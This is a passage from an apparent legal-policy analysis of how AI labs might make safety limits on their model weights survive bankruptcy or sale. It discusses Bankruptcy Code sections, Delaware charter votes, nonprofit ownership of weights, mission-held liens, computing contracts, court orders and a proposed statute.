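There is little evidence to draw on. These companies were small, and few of them owned models that a leading lab would want. None is known to have had a charter that put a binding limit on its models. Only the Character.AI case has led to a detailed public dispute over the sale of a working AI product, and that dispute is unresolved.

By Anthropic's own figures, its cash, short-term investments and listing proceeds come to about $213 billion. That could cover three years of purchase and lease commitments at the coming year's rate if it had no other costs, but it is less than a quarter of the total commitments. Anthropic would need revenue or new investment to pay the rest. Its commitments for the coming year are more than 1,500 times the cash that Character.AI's two sales would bring in.

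OpenAI publishes less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end that year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. In September 2025, press reports citing unnamed sources said that OpenAI expected to spend about $115 billion more than it took in by the end of 2029. These figures are more than a year old and the business has changed quickly, so they are a better guide to the scale of OpenAI's obligations than to its current position.

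Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has relied more visibly on secured debt. In mid-2025, before it became part of SpaceX, it raised $5 billion through secured notes and loans, according to its bank, Morgan Stanley. If a lab borrows against its main assets, its lenders can make a credit bid for them, as Near's lender did, and other creditors then have less room to bargain for a careful buyer.

A new company with an unknown backer could afford Character.AI, but few organisations could pay tens of billions of dollars for a frontier model and then run it. Most of them would be competitors, cloud providers or governments, so antitrust and national-security reviews would matter much more than they did in any of these cases. State officials would almost certainly get involved too, given that 42 attorneys general got involved in a sale worth less than $50 million in cash.

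Size also makes a rescue like Stability AI's more likely than a sale. A cloud provider that has built data centres for one customer would lose heavily if that customer closed, and might do better to cut the customer's bills or accept stock as payment. The lab would then keep its models and its charter, but the rescuers could demand changes to the charter before putting in any money. A class vote might matter more in that negotiation than in a bankruptcy court, because new investors who want the charter amended would still need the class's consent. If its holders refused, the investors could decline to invest and wait to buy the models in bankruptcy.

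## Writing limits that would still bind a buyer

None of the failed AI companies is known to have written a limit meant to survive a sale. A lab that wants one has to attach it to something besides its charter, such as the ownership of its weights, a secured debt, a supplier's contract, a court order or a statute. No court is known to have tested any of these devices on a frontier model, so predictions about them rest on cases about other kinds of property.

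### Clauses triggered by insolvency

A drafter might start with a clause that takes effect when the lab fails, for example one that passes the weights to a mission trust on insolvency. It would almost certainly fail. If such clauses worked, every supplier and lender would write one, and the estate would have nothing left to divide. Three sections of the Bankruptcy Code prevent this:

- *Section 541(c)* brings the lab's property into the estate despite a clause that would take it away because of insolvency or a bankruptcy filing.
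- *Section 363(l)* lets the estate use or sell the property despite such a clause.
- *Section 365(e)* stops the other party to a contract from ending or changing it solely because of such a clause.

The triggers the U.S. Code forbids include the debtor's "financial condition", so a clause that took effect when the lab's cash fell below $500 million would probably fail too.

A restriction is more likely to bind a buyer if it applies from the first day. The farm cooperative's bylaws in *Schauer* applied whether or not the holder was solvent, and the Eighth Circuit enforced them. A drafter can also choose a trigger unrelated to money. For instance, a licence might end if the licensee stops meeting a named security standard. Section 365(e) should not protect the licensee in that case, but the licensor would normally need the bankruptcy court's permission before ending the licence.

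### A class vote that covers collateral

A class-vote requirement adopted since August 2023 covers foreclosures and similar sales of collateral only if the charter expressly says so. The drafter should therefore state that the vote applies to transactions permitted by section 272(b) of Delaware's corporation law.

A lab that copies Stream TV's wording should make other changes to it. The wording covered "all or substantially all" of the company's assets or intellectual property, and a single dangerous model might not be substantially all of either. The Delaware Code counts a wholly owned subsidiary's assets as the parent's only for the statutory vote, so the charter should mention subsidiaries. It should also cover permanent licences, including nonexclusive ones.

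Proskauer's *Private Credit Restructuring Trends* (2023) advises lenders to check whether a borrower's charter contains such a clause, and to forbid the borrower from adding one while the loan is outstanding. For older class votes, which the 2023 rule does not affect, Greenberg Traurig's *Drafting of Corporate and M&A Documents for 2023 Delaware General Corporation Law* (2023) suggests that companies and investors consider an amendment letting the board sell collateral on its own. A mission trust should refuse to approve that amendment.

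Even an express clause probably cannot stop a foreclosure, because the lender is not a party to the charter and section 272(b) preserves whatever rights a secured lender has under other law. The veto would work better if it applied when the company takes out the loan. Section 272(a) lets a charter require stockholders' consent before the board pledges assets. If the mission trust must approve any pledge of the weights, the trust can refuse, and then no lender can foreclose on them or make a credit bid for them.

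Outside bankruptcy, this combination should hold well. The statute protects a good-faith buyer if the board overestimated the debt relative to the collateral, but it does not excuse the lack of a class vote that the charter expressly required. In bankruptcy, section 303 of Delaware's corporation law would probably still override the vote requirement.

### Weights owned by a separate entity

Suppose a nonprofit owns a lab's weights and licenses them to the operating company. If the operating company fails, its estate contains the licence but not the weights. The nonprofit can refuse a buyer it does not trust, because section 365(c)(1) generally bars the estate from assigning a nonexclusive intellectual property licence without the licensor's consent.

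The licence should be nonexclusive, since the rule for exclusive licences is unsettled. It should treat a change in the operating company's ownership as a transfer, or a competitor could buy the stock through a chapter 11 plan. It should make the nonprofit the owner of any later versions of the model that the operating company trains. The same agreement should also license patents and human-written code that the company needs to run the model, because the law on trade secret licences is less certain.

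This is also the one place where a clause triggered by bankruptcy might work. Section 365(e) has an exception that leaves a contract unprotected if other law excuses the licensor from dealing with a trustee or a new licensee and the licensor does not consent. Courts that disagree about section 365(c)(1) may disagree about this exception too, so the nonprofit should not depend on it.

A trustee's best argument for undoing a lab's transfer of its weights to a nonprofit would be that the lab received too little for them. Under section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee can undo a transfer made in the two years before the filing if the lab received less than reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent or left with too little capital. State laws often reach back four years. If a lab spent $2 billion training a model, assigned it to a nonprofit for $1 and a short licence while already short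 of money, and filed for bankruptcy 18 months later, a trustee would have a good case.

The same section covers transfers made with actual intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" creditors, even by a solvent company. If founders write that the structure exists to keep the models away from creditors, that statement would be evidence of that intent. They would do better to set up the structure while the lab is financially healthy, tell lenders about it, and record the safety reasons for it.

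The problem arises again with every new model, so the nonprofit should own each one from the start and pay the lab for training it, in cash or in licence rights of similar value. An independent valuation at the time would help in a later dispute.

A trustee could instead ask the court to merge the two entities into one estate, a remedy called *substantive consolidation*. In *Owens Corning* (2005), the Third Circuit allowed this only if the entities ignored their separateness before bankruptcy so completely that creditors treated them as one, or if their affairs are now so tangled that separating them would hurt every creditor. The nonprofit therefore needs its own accounts, records, advisers and copies of the weights. A board with mostly the lab's directors on it would weaken the nonprofit's case against consolidation.

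Making the owner a nonprofit helps keep it out of an affiliate's bankruptcy. In 2018 the Eighth Circuit refused to let creditors of the Archdiocese of Saint Paul and Minneapolis bring its parishes and other affiliates into the archdiocese's estate. Creditors cannot force a nonprofit into bankruptcy, and the court would not let them reach the same result through consolidation. The Third Circuit has not adopted that rule, so a Delaware judge would not have to follow it.

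Separate ownership by a nonprofit is probably the most durable private way to keep limits on the weights, if the founders set it up early and run it properly. It is vulnerable when the company next borrows, because a lender that sees the nonprofit owns the valuable property will ask it to guarantee the debt and pledge the weights. If the nonprofit agrees, the lender can foreclose on the weights even though the company doesn't own them.

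### A lien held for the mission

A foundation acting as mission trustee could lend to the lab and take a second lien on its models, behind the main lender's. As a secured creditor, it would be entitled to notice of a sale, could object to it, and could bid the debt it is owed instead of cash at the auction. How useful those rights are depends mostly on the size of the loan.

Take a lab worth $7 billion that owes $4 billion to a senior lender. A junior creditor cannot use its own debt to pay the senior one. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Credit Bid (Round 2)* explains that it can credit bid only the part of its offer above the cash needed to pay the senior lender. Ignoring costs, the two loans compare as follows:

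| | Second lien of $0.5 billion | Second lien of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total secured debt | $4.5 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Cash needed to match a $7.0 billion bid | $6.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Highest bid with $4.0 billion in cash | $4.5 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Price that clears the lien without consent | Above $4.5 billion | Above $7.0 billion, in courts that count the full debt |

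If the mission trustee's lien is only $0.5 billion, the trustee is a minor creditor. A $7 billion bid from a careless competitor would pay off the lien in full and remove it. The trustee could object to the buyer, but it would have no financial grounds for doing so.

With the large lien, the mission trustee can bid $4 billion in cash and $3 billion of the debt it is owed, so a rival would have to pay more than the lab is worth to outbid it. But the trustee still has to find the $4 billion. The senior lender might agree to leave its loan in place. The trustee would then own the models and owe $4 billion secured on them, and the senior lender could foreclose if the trustee later defaulted.

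The large lien becomes more useful if the lab loses value. Suppose the best outside bid is only $5 billion. The third condition in section 363(f) requires a price greater than the "aggregate value of all liens". The bid would still meet that condition with the small lien, but with the large lien the result would depend on how the court reads the condition.

Markell (2008), in *Clear Channel Outdoor, Inc. v. Knupfer*, measured liens by the full debt they secured. A lender owed more than $40 million had bought development land in Burbank, California, with a credit bid, and the sale order removed a $2.5 million junior lien without paying its holder. An appellate panel in the Ninth Circuit left the sale in place but reversed the removal of the lien. It also held that section 363(m), which protects completed sales, does not protect the removal of a lien. Foley & Lardner's *Clear Channel Affects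 Debtors' Ability to Sell Assets Under Section 363* (2008) notes that the reasoning could also apply to cash sales.

Under that decision, the $5 billion buyer would need to get the mission trustee's consent or meet another of the statutory conditions. Courts that count only the part of a lien that the property can cover would value the $3 billion lien at $1 billion and might let the sale proceed. Delaware judges are free to take either view.

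A lien that survives the sale secures only payment, so a buyer could pay the debt and then use the models as it liked. The mission trustee also could not demand safety conditions as adequate protection, because the U.S. Code describes that protection as compensation for lost value.

The senior lender would try to remove even this much influence before lending. In the contract between the two lenders, called an intercreditor agreement, the second lender usually promises not to oppose a section 363 sale that the senior lender has approved, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2009). Courts have enforced clear waivers. A fund that had bought second-lien debt of the broadcaster ION Media fought the company's plan despite having waived its right to do so. Judge Peck held that the fund had no standing and suggested that it might owe damages, according to Davis Polk's *Insolvency and Restructuring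 Update* (2009).

Unclear wording helps the junior lender. In the sale of the power company Boston Generating, the second-lien lenders could object because their agreement did not expressly forbid it (Weil's *Senior Lenders “Shocked” By Sale Order Holding Second Liens Have Standing*), but the court still approved the sale (Chapman, 2010, *In Re Boston Generating, LLC*). A mission trustee should insist on an express right to object. It also needs an express right to bid once it has offered enough cash to pay the senior lender, a right junior lenders commonly seek (vLex's *Credit Bidding in Practice*).

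The debt must also be real. A $3 billion lien that the lab granted for nothing would be easy to attack as a fraudulent transfer. If the lien secured an older loan, the bankruptcy trustee could normally attack it as a preference if the lab granted it in the 90 days before filing, or in the year before filing if the mission trustee was an insider, as a trust that controls the board probably is. A lien securing a promise to pay $3 billion if the lab breaks its safety rules would also face the objection that the payment is a penalty, which courts do not enforce.

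A lender with a valid claim can generally bid the full amount of that claim, whatever it paid for the loan. But *Credit Bidding Considerations for Distressed Debt Investors* (Haker, 2015) describes a Virginia case in which the court limited the bid of DSP Acquisition, which had bought a newspaper publisher's loan at a discount in order to take over the business. Without telling the publisher, DSP recorded claims against radio-tower assets that the original loan did not cover. The court capped its credit bid at $13.9 million, on a loan originally worth $45.8 million. A Tennessee judge later declined to treat discouraging other bidders as enough reason by itself to limit a credit bid.

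A mission trustee would also be lending in order to control the buyer. It should therefore disclose that aim, take a properly recorded lien on the weights, code and data, and let the seller run the auction.

### Use conditions in computing contracts

A cloud contract could forbid certain uses of the provider's chips, such as running a model without agreed safeguards. When a buyer offers adequate assurance that it will perform the contract, the provider could ask for evidence that the buyer can meet the safety terms as well as pay.

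A condition on using the machines should apply to every user and should not mention a sale. Section 365(f) overrides terms that restrict assignment of the contract or let the provider end it because of an assignment. A clause requiring a mission trust to approve each new customer would probably fail, but a rule against running unsecured copies of the weights has a good chance of binding a buyer.

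Congress has given shopping-centre landlords stronger protection. When the estate assigns a lease in a shopping centre, the U.S. Code requires assurance that the new tenant will respect limits on how it uses the premises and will not disrupt the mix of shops. No similar provision covers computing, so a provider would have to rely on the general test, and a trustee would argue that this test is mainly about money.

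The provider can also waive its own terms, and a provider owed $300 million might do so to get paid. The contract could name a foundation that can enforce the safety terms and must approve any change to them. Even then, the terms would bind the buyer only as long as it needed that provider's machines.

### Undertakings and orders that name successors

OpenAI's memorandum with California binds only its parties. A stronger commitment would name "successors and assigns" and define them to include anyone who acquires the weights. But two parties cannot bind a third merely by describing it in their contract, so this wording would serve mainly as a warning to the buyer.

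The lab would do better to promise not to transfer the weights to anyone who has not first signed the same undertaking. That promise would restrict the lab's own conduct, and an attorney general could ask for an injunction before the sale. A trustee would answer that the undertaking is a contract the estate can reject, and that any remaining right is an interest the court can clear.

A court order puts officials in a better position, because a trustee cannot treat an ordinary injunction as a contract. Outside bankruptcy, orders can sometimes bind the buyer of a business. In *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the buyer of a bottling business to help remedy the seller's unlawful dismissal of a worker, because the buyer had known about the case. Bankruptcy courts have been less willing to let such duties pass to buyers, as the Trans World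 Airlines and Verity decisions show.

An older undertaking is therefore unlikely to bind a buyer by itself. It is mainly useful because it gives an official a reason to appear at the hearing and wording to put into the sale order. The order can then bind the buyer directly, as it bound TTAM in the 23andMe case. To bind later owners, the order should forbid the buyer from transferring the weights unless the next owner accepts the same terms and the court or the official has received notice.

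### A statute for safety promises

Congress could protect safety promises as it protects some privacy promises. If a lab had published a restriction on using, releasing or transferring a model, the estate could sell the model to a buyer that accepted the restriction. Before approving a sale to any other buyer, the court would need a report from an independent safety examiner.

A safety statute copied directly from the privacy rule would have the same weaknesses. In the 23andMe case, Judge Walsh considered only the policies in force on the filing date. A safety statute should also cover promises made in the year or two before filing, so that a failing lab could not escape them by deleting them the week before it filed. It should also apply when the estate moves a model into a subsidiary and sells the subsidiary.

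The examiner would need access to the model and its test results, and more time than the seven days before a hearing that the Code guarantees a privacy ombudsman. The statute should also specify who can enforce the promise after closing. Walsh refused to order TTAM to act in customers' "best interests" partly because nobody was responsible for enforcing such a promise.

The seemingly simpler approach of copying section 363(o), the exception for buyers of consumer loans, would preserve a safety policy only if another law first attached the policy to the AI model. Section 363(o) works because a borrower's defences already follow the debt outside bankruptcy, but a safety policy does not follow a model in the same way.

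A trustee could still argue that a promise was too vague or did not cover the proposed sale. A lender could avoid the statute by foreclosing outside bankruptcy, unless states changed Article 9 to match. Labs might respond by promising less, just as companies can write privacy policies that allow a transfer. A law that set minimum duties for whoever held a dangerous model would avoid that problem, because it would not depend on what the seller had promised.

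Congress has not passed a statute imposing such limits, but a well-drafted one would be more reliable than any private arrangement, because a trustee could not reject it and a lender could not bargain it away. It would also bind labs whose founders never wanted a limit.

### What durable limits cost

These devices would make borrowing harder or more expensive. If the weights account for $5 billion of a lab's $7 billion value and a nonprofit owns them, only $2 billion of property is left to secure a $4 billion loan. A lender might cut the loan in half or charge a higher interest rate. One extra percentage point on $4 billion is $40 million a year, which the lab could otherwise spend on security.

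Other creditors would lose too. In the lien example, a $7 billion sale leaves them $2.5 billion if the mission trustee holds the small lien and nothing if it holds the large one. That is fair if the foundation really lent the lab $3 billion. It is much harder to defend if the lab gave away a lien or its weights, because the creditors who lose money to the mission could include someone the model had injured.

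A limit that no one can remove will stay in force even if it turns out to be a mistake. A ban on copying weights outside the company might prevent independent researchers from studying a dangerous model. A duty to delete old models could destroy evidence of how one caused an accident. A rule based on the computing power used in training could miss a later model that was just as capable but needed less of it.

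The drafter can let an independent body change the limit, but creditors will then press that body for a waiver when the lab is short of cash. In the Stream TV dispute, the Rajans responded to a better offer by asking for jobs and pay. The body's members would be harder to influence if they received nothing from the lab, the lenders or the buyer. The document could also require them to publish their reasons for any waiver and wait 30 days before it takes effect, though a lab that needed rescue within a week might fail before then.
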